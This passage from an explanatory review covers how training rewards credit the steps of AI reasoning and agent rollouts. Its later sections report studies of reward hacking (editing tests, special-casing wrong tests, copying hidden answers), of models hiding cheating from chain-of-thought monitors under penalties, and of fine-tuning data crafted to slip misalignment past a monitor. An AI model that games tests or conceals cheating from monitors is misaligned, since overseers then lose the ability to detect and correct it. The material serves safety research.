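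It is less clear that the gain came from crediting corrections. In a smaller comparison, Yang and colleagues trained two scorers on the same solutions, one using the labels up to the first error and the other using all the labels. Using all the labels raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2%. But the first-error scorer also reached 79.2% when it was given extra solutions so that both scorers had the same number of labels. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the scorer trained on all the labels still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Labelling past the first error clearly makes each solution more useful for training, but the evidence that it helps when the number of labels is equal is weak.

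The rules protect the retraction but still leave steps 2 and 3 of the example marked as wrong. A reader of a proof wants this, because a false step should never count as true. In training, though, a low score makes the model less likely to write such steps again, and some of them are guesses that a good solver has to risk.

### Removing what the model has retracted

Xie and colleagues still sampled continuations, but they had a language model check whether each successful one explicitly corrected the step being scored. If it did, the continuation counted as a failure for that step, so a recovery no longer raised the score of the mistake. In the example, if all five successful continuations from step 2 depend on retracting it, its count falls from five to zero. Step 1's count stays at seven because none of its successful continuations had to retract it.

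After this correction, labels agreed with human ones on 67% to 71% of steps. Xie and colleagues then trained a scorer in several rounds, each time replacing any label that differed too much from the scorer's prediction. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a scorer must identify the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The combined score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones, and to 57.4 after the extra rounds.

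The better scorer had less effect on answer accuracy. In one comparison, choosing among eight solutions gave 71.5% accuracy with the original scorer and 75.9% with the final one, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't use the scorer in reinforcement learning. If a developer did, a mistake that is later corrected would score lower than before, because the final scorer was designed to give such mistakes low scores.

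Jia and colleagues suggest an approach that could penalize a wrong step less if the model later corrects it. They would score only the part of the derivation that the model has not withdrawn. Each claim is a point in a diagram, with arrows from the claims that support it. Retracting a claim deletes its point. The scorer then estimates the probability that the remaining derivation contains an error.

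With a perfect scorer, the error probability after each step of the example would be 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. It falls at step 4, when the model withdraws steps 2 and 3. If a developer rewarded each step by how much it lowered the error probability, step 2 would get −1, step 4 would get +1 and the others would get 0.

Whether training then discourages the mistake depends on how it adds up the scores. If each step gets only its own score, training discourages step 2. But the version of GRPO that uses step scores gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step and all later ones. Leaving aside normalisation, step 2 would get −1 + 1 = 0, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. The retraction would get +1, and an uncorrected mistake would keep its −1. The model would gain nothing by making mistakes in order to correct them, because the scores of a mistake and its correction add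 up to zero. The sum isn't perfectly fair, since step 3, which only built on the mistake, would also get +1.

Jia and colleagues have not tested this proposal. Their experiments used a scorer trained on solutions without retractions, with only final answers as labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method of its kind.

The idea also requires a reliable way to tell when the model has really withdrawn a step. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often stated a correction but kept using the faulty logic. In such a case, deleting the old step from the diagram would hide an error that is still part of the reasoning.

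### Lighter penalties for dead ends

Two other methods change how much each part of a rollout contributes to training, and both have results from reinforcement learning.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) groups consecutive steps into "thoughts" instead of checking whether every step is correct. It treats failed and successful attempts differently.

The method of He and colleagues uses a language model to compare the chain of thought in a failed attempt with the final solution. Thoughts that fed into the wrong solution keep the usual negative advantage, and the others get zero. For the date parser, suppose the agent drops its time-zone guess, settles on a wrong diagnosis and submits it. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives every token in this attempt −0.58. With He and colleagues' method, the wrong diagnosis still gets −0.58 but the time-zone guess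 gets 0. This spares an honest dead end without anyone judging whether it was a good idea.

In a successful attempt, the grader first finds the place where the model noticed an error, then traces the error to its source and checks the steps in between. The noticing counts as correct, so that training doesn't discourage it. The wrong thoughts lose an amount proportional to the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. If that amount equals the share itself, a wrong thought gets the following advantages:

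| Successes out of 8 | Correct thoughts | Wrong thoughts later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 − 0.25 = +1.48 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 − 0.88 = −0.50 |

Training still encourages wrong steps that the model later corrects when the problem is hard, but discourages them when the problem is easy. This makes sense because a model that can already solve a problem has less need to explore.

He and colleagues compared this method with standard GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 63.8% to 67.2% after 214 training steps, while with GRPO it reached 65.3% after 400. A smaller model's average rose from 48.1% to 50.1%, compared with 49.6% with GRPO. Sparing dead ends in failed attempts seems to explain some of the improvement. With only that half of the method, the smaller model went from 22.5% to 25.0% on AIME 2025, though it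 gained just 1.2 points on AIME 2024. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter grader with a 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed the results, probably because matching a thought to a solution is easier than checking the thought itself.

The method assumes that the final solution accurately reflects the reasoning behind it, which is risky when a model has a reason to hide a shortcut. If an agent guesses a result and then presents a tidy derivation, the guess won't match anything in the solution and will go unpunished if the attempt fails. An agent that considers editing the test file and decides against it also gets zero for that plan, which is reasonable.

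Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a process reward model only to find the first error in a failed attempt. They reward the text before the error and penalize everything from the error onward. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the steps before that error made up 34% of the total.

The correct opening of a failed attempt can be valuable. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from such an opening. Some of these successes may be due to the extra tries, since continuing 32 openings 32 times each adds 1,024 attempts.

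A correct opening gets a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a full success, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and each of the six failures is correct for its first 34%. Each failure then averages 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, and the group averages (2 + 6 × 0.17)/8 ≈ 0.38. The correct openings get 0.5 − 0.38 = +0.12, and the rest of each failed attempt gets −0.38. Without the reward for openings, the whole failed attempt would get −0.25, so the method protects the start of a failed attempt but penalizes the rest more heavily.

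In the six-step example, the answer is right, so the method leaves the mistake and its correction alone, and both share the reward for success. But if the model had mistakenly written 15 + 10 − 5 = 19 at the end, only step 1 would get the smaller reward. The retraction at step 4 and the correct count at step 5 would get −0.38, the same as the original mistake.

Even so, the method beat GRPO on all three models that Liu and colleagues trained, raising average accuracy over eight sets of problems from 33.7% to 35.4%, from 36.6% to 38.0% and from 42.9% to 44.8%. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points, so the harsher treatment of late corrections didn't narrow the search overall. Adding the average step score directly to the reward, as earlier researchers had done, gave lower accuracy than GRPO on all three models.

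The models also learned to exploit the scoring. Because each step had to begin with a number, a model could split one large step containing an error into many small ones. More of its text then came before the first error and earned the reward. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the correct opening unrewarded. To guard against a similar trick, He and colleagues give one reward for each thought, however many steps it contains.

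### Wrong steps and steps not worth trying

Avoiding errors is a poor goal if a model can meet it by giving up. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, show how training can lead a model to do this. They wrote puzzles in which a model must work out a dish's price from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In half of the puzzles, they removed a link from the chain, so the right answer was "Unknown".

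After training with GRPO on the final answer, all three small models tested got 100% of the unanswerable puzzles right and 0% of the answerable ones, the same as a model that always answers "Unknown". Before training, the models had solved less than 1% of the answerable puzzles, so an honest attempt at a derivation almost never earned a reward, while "Unknown" was right half the time.

The researchers avoided this collapse by adding a correct solution to every group of attempts, as if the model had written it. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 65.7%, 60.6% and 99.3%. The added solutions explored every branch of the puzzle, trying the successful one last, so training rewarded text that contained many dead ends.

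The collapse came from an outcome reward, so it isn't evidence against scoring steps. But a scorer that checked only for errors could easily have the same weakness, because an answer of "Unknown" contains no false step, while a long derivation has many places to go wrong. A useful score also has to reflect whether a step was worth taking.

Whether a step is worth taking is a separate question from whether it is correct. The date-parser agent's time-zone guess was false but worth testing once. Testing it again would waste time, even though it would add no false statement.

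People and models find it hard to judge a step's usefulness by reading it. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for models that answer questions by searching for documents. Agreement between its labels and a second set was measured with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the text added useful new information.

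An alternative is to estimate usefulness from results. Setlur and colleagues proposed this in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). If *V*<sub>t</sub> is the chance of reaching the right answer after step *t*, the step's progress is

*V*<sub>t</sub> − *V*<sub>t−1</sub>.

The chance of success is estimated from the continuations of a second model, called a prover. The choice of prover matters because a very strong one may recover from any mistake and a very weak one may never succeed, and in both cases nearly every step shows no progress.

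With the invented counts from the six-step example, progress is −2/8 at the mistake, −1/8 at the false total and +3/8 at the retraction. Unlike the hard labels, these scores show both the error and the repair.

Suppose the fault in the date parser is equally likely to be any of four things, and the agent has time to test two of them. Its chance of success is 2/4, or 50%. If it tests the time zones and they turn out to be the fault, the chance rises to 100%. If they don't, one test remains for three possible faults, and the chance falls to 33%. The average over both results is ¼ × 100% + ¾ × 33% = 50%, so running the test neither raises nor lowers the chance of success on average. Repeating the test after it has ruled out the time zones would use up the agent's last try and lower its chance from 33% to zero.

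Progress therefore distinguishes a sensible guess from a pointless one only if the developer scores the decision before the result is known or averages over many attempts. A score taken after this one test would fall by 17 points just because the agent was unlucky.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses relative scores, in this case to train models to write software tests that expose bugs. It labels a step by comparing how often continuations from that step succeed with how often continuations from the text before it succeed. When people checked 450 of the labels, they changed 46, or about 10%. But if no continuation from the earlier text succeeded, the method uses a fixed rule instead, and the step counts as good only if at least half of its continuations succeed. A step that raised the chance of success from zero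 to three in eight would therefore count as bad, even though it might be the most important step in the solution. This is most likely to happen on hard problems.

### When cheating counts as progress

Developers have more reason to measure progress in agents than in mathematics, because an action such as opening a file is neither true nor false. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate its value from what happens later. But any fault in how the developer measures success will also affect that estimate.

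Suppose an honest attempt at the date parser succeeds 25% of the time, and the developer scores the work with whatever test file the agent leaves behind. Once the agent writes that it could make the tests always pass, many of its continuations will do so, and the chance of reward might rise to 90%. The plan to cheat then counts as 65 percentage points of progress before the agent has changed anything, which is more than any honest step is likely to earn.

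If the agent then writes that the developer wants a working parser and drops the plan, its chance of reward falls back to 25%, so progress scoring gives this refusal −65 points. When training adds later scores to each step's own, the refusal's score cancels the plan's, leaving the plan with zero, but the refusal keeps its full penalty. An outcome reward would at least have given both sentences the same advantage.

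If the developer scores the work with a clean copy of the tests, the step scores change sign, much as an outcome reward does. The plan to cheat might now lower the chance of success from 25% to 5%, and dropping it would raise the chance again, so progress scoring would discourage the plan and encourage dropping it.

A clean grader doesn't help when the cheat produces the right answer. Wang and colleagues hid the answers to mathematics problems in the prompts as ID numbers, so a model that copied the number was correct under any grader. Its chance of success would jump to nearly 100% as soon as it adopted the number. Their detector, TRACE, treats a high chance of reward early in the reasoning as a sign of cheating. Progress scoring would instead reward the jump, and would give almost nothing to an honest derivation written afterwards, because the chance of success could hardly rise further.

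## Should failed attempts stay in the examples a model imitates?

Imitation involves no scores, but the developer still has to decide whether the example texts should include failed attempts. A model trained on errors may learn to make them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe a text that derives B from A, admits the mistake and derives C instead. Plain imitation of this text also makes the model more likely to take the false step to B, though the developer would rather it went straight to C.

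One remedy is *masking*. The developer keeps the text as it is but drops the erroneous tokens from the training sum, which becomes

−Σ *m*<sub>t</sub> log P(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *m*<sub>t</sub> is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the masked tokens when it learns the ones that follow. In principle it learns what to write after an error without learning to write the error. For the date-parser agent's time-zone guess, the options are:

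| Treatment of the guess | Makes the guess more likely? | Teaches the model to recover from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Yes | Yes |
| Mask it | No | Yes |
| Delete it and its refutation | No | No |

Masking has a cost, because someone has to mark where each error begins and ends, and errors and corrections are often interwoven.

### Search traces against clean solutions

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues kept failed attempts in the training data. They had simple search programs work through 500,000 problems in the number game Countdown and record every position they visited. Only 57% of these traces reached the target. They trained one model on all the traces and another on only an optimal solution to each problem. On new problems, the first model solved 51.3% and the second 25.7%, even though the first had seen far fewer correct solutions.

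The comparison favours the search model, because a trace counts as correct if the solution appears anywhere in it. That model can make many attempts in one text, while the model trained on clean solutions gets only one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on clean solutions could use its share to write many short, independent answers, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It then beat the search model in Countdown but lost to it in hard Sudoku puzzles.

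Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution has three moves, while a hard Sudoku may have 61 empty cells. A model that gets each move right 95% of the time gets three in a row right 86% of the time, but 61 in a row only 4%. Backtracking keeps most of the correct cells that a fresh attempt would throw away.

Qin and colleagues also found that the search model in Countdown had copied the faults of the search program that wrote its training texts, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems. The model trained on clean solutions solved most of its problems within ten attempts, by a noticeably different route. Making the search model larger didn't help, since the program it imitated solved only 57% of the problems. In Sudoku the program solved 98%, and larger models did improve. Writing out every step also wasted computation. When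 the researchers shortened the traces by leaving out one intermediate step, the search model roughly caught up with the other model.

Failed branches can be worth keeping, but a model that imitates an inefficient search learns to search inefficiently. Later reinforcement learning can undo some of this inefficiency. After training with GRPO, the Countdown search model solved nearly 70% of problems, more than the program it had learned from.

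### Errors in half the steps

The failed lines in a Countdown trace are mostly correct arithmetic that misses the target. Ye and colleagues tested steps that were wrong, using computer-generated school mathematics problems in which each step works out one quantity from earlier ones. Before some steps, they inserted the start of a calculation that needed quantities the solution hadn't yet worked out. A marker then withdrew the false start, and the solution continued correctly.

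They trained models from scratch with different error rates, but always on the same number of tokens, so a model that saw more errors saw fewer problems. Average accuracy across all their tests was:

| Chance of an error at each step | Errors not masked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

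More errors gave better results, and masking made almost no difference. On one of the hardest sets of problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when half of the steps had an error inserted and nothing was masked.

The models also made far fewer errors than their training texts contained. With a 20% error rate, a 16-step solution in the training data has four false starts on average, counting repeated ones. A model trained on these solutions made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems. A model trained with a 50% rate made two to four, compared with about 16 in a training solution of that length. Masking reduced the number further.

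Ye and colleagues explain this by how the model picks its words. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight possible errors, and half of the training texts contain an error there. Each error then appears in about 6% of the texts on average, and each correct continuation in 25%. A model that favours the most likely continuation will usually choose a correct one. This protection depends on the errors being varied, because a single error that appeared in half of the texts would be the most likely continuation.

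Whether the corrections are real also matters. In another version, Ye and colleagues replaced the errors with steps taken at random from later in the same solution. This is much easier to do with ordinary texts, but some of those steps were already possible, so the text retracted correct steps. At a rate of 10%, accuracy still rose to 95.5%. At 50% it fell to 74.6%, well below the model that had seen no errors, and masking didn't help (73.1%). The model may have learned to retract good steps, which masking wouldn't prevent because it hides the supposed error but still trains the retraction. Reasoning models often write sham corrections of their own, so a developer who trains a model to imitate their raw output can't assume that the results for perfect corrections will carry over.

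### When light fine-tuning is enough

The benefit disappeared when Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on error-free solutions and added the corrections by fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains small additions to it. With a 20% error rate and the smallest additions, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2%, or to 90.5% with masking. Larger additions brought it back only to about 92%, or 93% with masking. Retraining the whole model on as many tokens as it had seen originally raised accuracy to 96.9%, with or without masking.

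The model could already detect errors, but it lacked the ability to repair them. With a very small adjustment, it recognised impossible steps more than 99% of the time. However, rewriting a step whenever it detected an error raised accuracy on one hard set only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning on unmasked errors seems to teach the errors more easily than the repairs, so masking is worth the effort in that situation.

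Light fine-tuning worked better for Beresnev and colleagues, who used a similar method to teach Sudoku to Qwen3-4B. Ordinary pretraining had probably already exposed their model to many corrections, whereas Ye and colleagues' model had never been exposed to any. The training texts were also different. A program checked every move, and when a line of play failed, it created a training example in which the model had to name the earlier point to return to and explain why. At test time, the software replaced the failed branch with a short summary so that the model wouldn't try the same thing again. The model learned to continue from these summaries but did not learn to write them.

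These lessons helped on every task, compared with fine-tuning on successful paths alone:

| Task | Successful paths only | With lessons from failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Network of one-way links | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The gain is largest on the network task because the model can't see dead ends in advance and so can hardly succeed without going back. Some of the improvement also came from the training procedure, which alternated between exploring and learning. When Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh model once on all the collected Sudoku examples, it reached only 69% to 74%. Going through the failed branches three times instead of once made the model better at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

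### Wrong answers that show good habits

A failed attempt can be useful even if it never reaches the right answer. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that were both poor at Countdown. The same reinforcement learning brought Qwen to about 60% but Llama to only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already habitually checked its results and abandoned failed approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

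The researchers then had Llama imitate solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every solution it had imitated ended in a wrong answer. When it instead imitated placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, so the gain didn't come from longer answers.

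These results are the most direct evidence for keeping honest failures, but they cover only one game and one stage of training. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only correct answers, so it could remove bad guesses the model had picked up. A developer who stopped after imitation might get a model that checks its work carefully but is still often wrong.

### Cheating plans that come to nothing

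A model may learn a good or bad habit from a text regardless of whether the text's answer is right. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn a bad habit even from texts with honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one. An honest program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to write a special case for it.

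The experiment had three stages:

1. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model checked for special cases, and a person looked for any it had missed and removed two or three. This left 146 examples.
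3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, reasoning included, but took out the prompt that encouraged cheating.

The trained model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, although every program it had imitated was honest. When the researchers left the prompt encouraging cheating in the training examples, cheating went down, so the honest programs were not harmful in themselves. With the prompt included, the examples showed a request to cheat followed by an honest program. Without it, they showed unrequested reasoning about how to pass the tests, and the model apparently learned to reason that way by default. The reverse also seems to hold. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that trained on actual cheating under prompts that requested it and did not learn to cheat.

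Much of the reasoning in the 146 examples was innocent. Half of the texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Noticing a wrong test is legitimate, and a developer would want to hear about it, so these figures shouldn't be read as counts of plans to cheat.

The texts that considered a special case ended differently. In one, the model wrote that it could work around the wrong test "if required" but would "initially implement the correct logic first", which postpones the cheat without refusing it. In another, it chose to produce accurate results because that was the function's purpose. In a third, it planned to return the wrong value in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then gave a correct program without explanation. Only the second clearly rejects the cheat. Azarbal and colleagues didn't separate these groups, so their experiment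 shows that thoughts of cheating can do harm when the model doesn't act on them, but not that they do so when the model explicitly rejects them.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the visible reasoning. Models can pass on traits to copies of themselves through data that seems unrelated to the trait, so the encouraging prompt might have had a hidden influence on the honest programs. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's texts. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than they did when the encouraging prompt stayed in the training examples. The researchers conclude that hidden influence can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a better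 test. Several readers proposed this, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable.

The different result for the GPT-4.1 models suggests that the examples have two opposing effects. The reasoning makes a model more likely to consider cheating, and the honest ending makes it less likely to act on the idea. As one reader pointed out, if a model already considers cheating most of the time, the reasoning can't make it do so much more often, so the honest ending matters more.

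### Removing the harmful part

Deleting the harmful parts of the text may not solve the problem either. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of agents at work. In the first set, the agents sometimes did things like shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. For the second set, a language model removed every such action from the same records. A third set contained only harmless records from the start. Dixit then measured how often the trained models leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace:

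| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless | 15.5% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the model asked to write harmful records left traces of that purpose throughout them, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the steps. But even the harmless records raised the leak rate by 10.9 percentage points, so the harmful purpose accounts for at most 9.1 points of the 20-point increase that remained after filtering. All the leak rates come from a single test prompt, and the same models showed no scheming in another set of tests.

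Dixit's experiment supports Azarbal and colleagues on one point, that training data can carry over the effects of the prompt that produced it even after a filter has removed the bad behaviour. It isn't a replication, because Dixit's records contain no chain of thought, so there was no plan for the agent to consider and reject.

A determined author can exploit this weakness in screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce fine-tuning texts that would make a small experimental model misaligned but still pass a monitor much like Anthropic's production monitors. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Because Claude searched for these texts deliberately, the result is little guide to how often ordinary training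 texts do the same by accident. It does mean that a developer can't treat a text as safe to imitate just because a monitor didn't flag it.

### Is a rejected plan like a corrected error?

On present evidence, it is safer for a model to imitate examples with corrected honest errors than examples where the reasoning includes a plan to cheat but the result is honest. Ye and colleagues put corrected errors in half of the steps, and their model became more accurate. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on only 146 honest programs, most of them with unremarkable reasoning, and it cheated more.

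But the experiments differ in many other ways, so the nature of the bad step may not explain their different results. Every error in the mathematics texts was immediately, explicitly and correctly retracted, while many of the cheating thoughts trailed off. The mathematics models were trained from scratch on a vast number of examples, while GPT-4o-mini was already trained and saw only 146 new ones. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned only a very small part of an already trained mathematics model on unmasked errors, its accuracy fell. The mathematics experiments also had no counterpart to the change of prompt that determined whether cheating rose or fell.

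There are still two reasons to expect imitating honest errors to affect a model differently from imitating plans to cheat. First, honest errors vary from problem to problem, so the model is unlikely to learn any particular one, whereas special-casing a test is much the same idea in every programming task, so many examples can reinforce it. Second, a false start in a mathematics problem doesn't help the model finish, but a plan to cheat gives it a way to pass a test that an honest program would fail. Once the model has written such a plan, it may well follow it.

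A fair test would use one model, one prompt and one set of problems. Some training texts would contain a wrong guess and its refutation, and others would contain a plan to cheat and an explicit refusal. The researchers would mask the guess or the plan in half of the texts, then count how often the trained model makes errors and how often it cheats on new problems.

Until someone runs such a test, the developer should treat the parts of the date-parser rollout differently. The time-zone guess and the abandoned rewrite can stay, since the agent really did test the guess and undo the rewrite. If the agent refused to edit the test file, the developer could mask the plan to edit it and keep the refusal, which should teach the model to reject the idea without teaching it to raise the idea. That is a guess based on how masking works, and Dixit's results suggest that a fresh rollout, produced without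 encouragement to cheat, would be safer than an edited one. In any case, the developer has to remove the false report of a full test run, because nothing later in the text corrects it.

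## What happens when reasoning is penalised for cheating or fabrication?

If a model's reasoning contains a plan to cheat, a developer who finds it can lower the reward for that attempt. When researchers at OpenAI tried this, the model cheated less, but its reasoning then mentioned almost none of the remaining cheating.

### Penalizing plans to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first checked whether a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. They had GPT-4o read rollouts from a much stronger reasoning model during its training on coding tasks. The stronger model had found two ways to avoid the tests, and both worked on nearly every task. The monitor caught 95% of these cheats when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions and final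 outputs.

The researchers then tested a penalty on a less advanced model. The agent got a small codebase with some failing tests and earned the reward if all the tests passed. In the prompt, the researchers told it not to edit the tests or the testing framework, but they deliberately left both editable. They counted a rollout as cheating if every test passed at the end and at least one failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This count is a minimum because it misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the code.

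One agent trained on the test results alone. A second agent also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor, which read its chain of thought but not its actions.

The first agent cheated more as training went on, and said it was cheating. By halfway through, the monitor's recall (the share of cheating rollouts it flagged) was almost perfect. The penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the first agent throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still learned to cheat at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

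The agent in OpenAI's published case, which replaced a test's assertion with a statement that does nothing, had trained under this penalty. In its reasoning, the agent lists possible causes of a fault and functions to check. Near the end, it mentions adapting the test to the program's behaviour as one of two options. Apart from that remark, the reasoning reads like the date-parser agent's honest guesses about time zones. Obfuscation can therefore make cheating look like a series of failed branches.

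Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter. The agent retried each task until the monitor accepted an attempt, with a limit of 32 attempts. Early in training, the penalized agent solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalized agent's accepted attempts but stayed low among the unpenalized agent's. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized agent's attempts, which left the task without an answer.

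### How cheating survives the penalty

The penalty applies to what the reasoning mentions, so a rollout can avoid it either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheat. Suppose that honest attempts at the date parser pass the tests 25% of the time and that cheating always passes them. The monitor flags 95% of cheats that appear in the reasoning, 5% of those that don't, and no honest attempts. An attempt earns 1 if it passes without a flag and 0 otherwise:

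| Attempt | Passes the tests | Avoids a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Cheat that the reasoning mentions | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention | 100% | 95% | 0.95 |

While nearly all cheats appear in the reasoning, honest attempts earn more than cheating, so training makes honest attempts more common. This would explain why the penalty helped at first. But if a few cheats happen to go unmentioned, each earns almost four times as much as an honest attempt, and training then favours unmentioned cheats. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever text came before a reward.

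A real monitor would also flag some honest attempts. The reward for honest attempts in this example would fall to 0.21 at the 17% false-alarm rate of Ren and colleagues' judges.

Baker and colleagues argue that a bad thought shouldn't matter unless it eventually affects an output. By that standard, an agent that plans to cheat but then drops the plan needs no penalty.

Baker and colleagues' experiment made concealment unusually easy because the cheat was simple. A monitor that read the agent's actions could also have detected the edited test. Models may find it hard to carry out more complicated cheats without working them out in writing, although Baker and colleagues expect them to get better at this. A developer who can detect the cheating itself can penalise that instead of the reasoning, which preserved legitimate performance in *Countdown-Code* (2026).

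### Low monitor scores with very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao (2026) argue in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that when a developer trains against a monitor, a low score is not evidence that the penalty worked. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The main cheat was to write the visible test's answer into the program.

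Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. This method resembles TRACE, the detector that cuts reasoning short, and suits cheats that require no reasoning. Both monitors had passed a preliminary check, ranking a cheating rollout as more suspicious than an honest one about 75% of the time.

Zhou and Tao trained the model three times against each monitor, changing only the random seed. The six runs ended as follows:

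| Training | Runs | Typical (median) monitor score | Cheating | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized, some cheating | 3 | 0 | 9–16% | 30–42% |
| Penalized, nearly all cheating | 3 | 0 | 88–94% | 1–3% |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0% |

In the runs with heavy cheating, the part of the reasoning that the monitor measured had changed, but the programs still cheated, and the monitor's score did not reveal it. For one monitor, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

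A third monitor, which read the model's internal activations, failed because the researchers had validated it at one point in the text but used it at another during training. Its score was near zero from the first recorded step, so it gave almost no penalty, and all three runs ended with at least 95% cheating.

Six runs of a small model are too few to estimate how often penalties work, but they show that the score alone isn't enough to judge whether a penalty worked. Zhou and Tao had to run the programs on hidden tests to find out what had happened.

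### Cheating that goes unmentioned without a penalty

Even when its reasoning isn't penalised, a model may cheat without mentioning it there. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with faulty rewards and no monitor. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model scored two responses that people liked equally and earned more for favouring the one written by Gemini. In the third, the model had to write a correct program but earned the reward only if the program passed some tests and failed others.

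After training on the faulty rewards, the models did what those rewards favoured in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% after training on the correct rewards. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating rollouts. Some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within the limit.

This seems to contradict Baker and colleagues, whose unpenalised agent mentioned nearly all of its cheating. The kind of cheating may explain the difference. An agent has to find the test files and work out how to change them, whereas a model needs no plan to write a longer answer or give a biased score. The model can reason about what the prompt asks for while training separately changes what it produces. Calling this "hiding" is misleading, because the model may never have put a plan into words.

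As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt told the model what the reward favoured. They had a language model compare rollouts that had earned different rewards and describe the pattern, then added the description to the training prompts. The model being trained then mentioned the faulty goal much more often in its reasoning, which makes cheating easier to find but doesn't remove it. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

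Penalties on outputs can affect reasoning too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) identifies two ways this happens. First, a model that learns to produce harmless-looking outputs may start writing harmless-looking reasoning as well. Second, each token depends on the ones before it, so harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking outputs, and rewarding the output reinforces both. For example, if a developer penalized the date-parser agent's report for admitting that it had edited a test, the admission might also disappear from the reasoning. The paper introduces a mitigation for each effect, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

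### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

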